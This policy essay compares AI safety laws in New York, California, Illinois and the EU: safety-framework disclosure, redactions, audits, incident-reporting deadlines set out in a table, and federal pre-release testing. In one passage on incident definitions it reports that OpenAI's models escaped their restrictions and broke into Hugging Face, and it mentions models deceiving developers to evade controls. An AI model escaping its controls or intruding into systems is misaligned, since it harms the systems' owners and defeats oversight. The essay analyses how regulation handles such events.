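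Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and allows redactions for trade secrets and public safety.

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice for these models describes how developers can comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter must give the EU's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each of their most capable models, without redactions unless a national security law requires them. The public gets at most a summary, from which companies may leave out sensitive commercial information and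 anything that would weaken their safeguards.

California requires companies to explain their redactions to the public, but no state official automatically reads the redacted text. The EU's AI Office reads the full text, but the public gets no list of what companies removed from the summary. A good system would combine the two, so that an authority that had read the full text could publish the companies' reasons and tell the public whether those reasons are credible.

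The EU code also requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. Charnock and colleagues note that SB 315, an Illinois law passed in 2026, goes further on company practices by requiring large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they are complying with the law.

All three of the main regimes require companies to report serious incidents, but to different authorities and on different schedules:

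| Rule | Deadline for the first report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days after the developer discovers a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable emergency authority in the 24-hour case |
| RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services |
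| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. When OpenAI's models escaped their restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, the harm was to computer systems. The EU code explicitly includes cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to evade its controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company's lawyers could plausibly argue that a break-in with no injuries fell outside both SB 53 categories.

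Incident reports are also mostly for officials. California exempts them from its public records law and will publish anonymised summaries once a year. Withholding the reports is reasonable while attackers could still use the flaws they describe, and it partly addresses the Frontier Model Forum's worry that companies will say less if every report becomes public.

None of these rules clearly requires a company to publish how much AI is speeding up its research. Evidence of a speedup doesn't count as an incident, and a company can treat most of it as a trade secret. The AI Office can at least demand documents from developers the Act covers. Britain has no comparable AI law for Byrne to cite.

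### Federal access before release

The US federal government has relied on voluntary arrangements. An executive order of June 2026 provided for companies to voluntarily give the government access to models before release. The government kept the subsequent framework confidential, and smaller developers and advocacy groups objected.

Some parts of such a framework, like a list of the attacks that the government tries on each model, could be hazardous to publish for the same reasons as an evaluator's test questions. But the rules on who may take part, how long a review lasts and what happens when a model does badly reveal nothing about how to misuse a model. Small developers need these rules to plan a release, and campaigners need them to judge whether the arrangement favours the large companies that can spend months talking to officials. The government could publish the rules and keep the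 test material secret.
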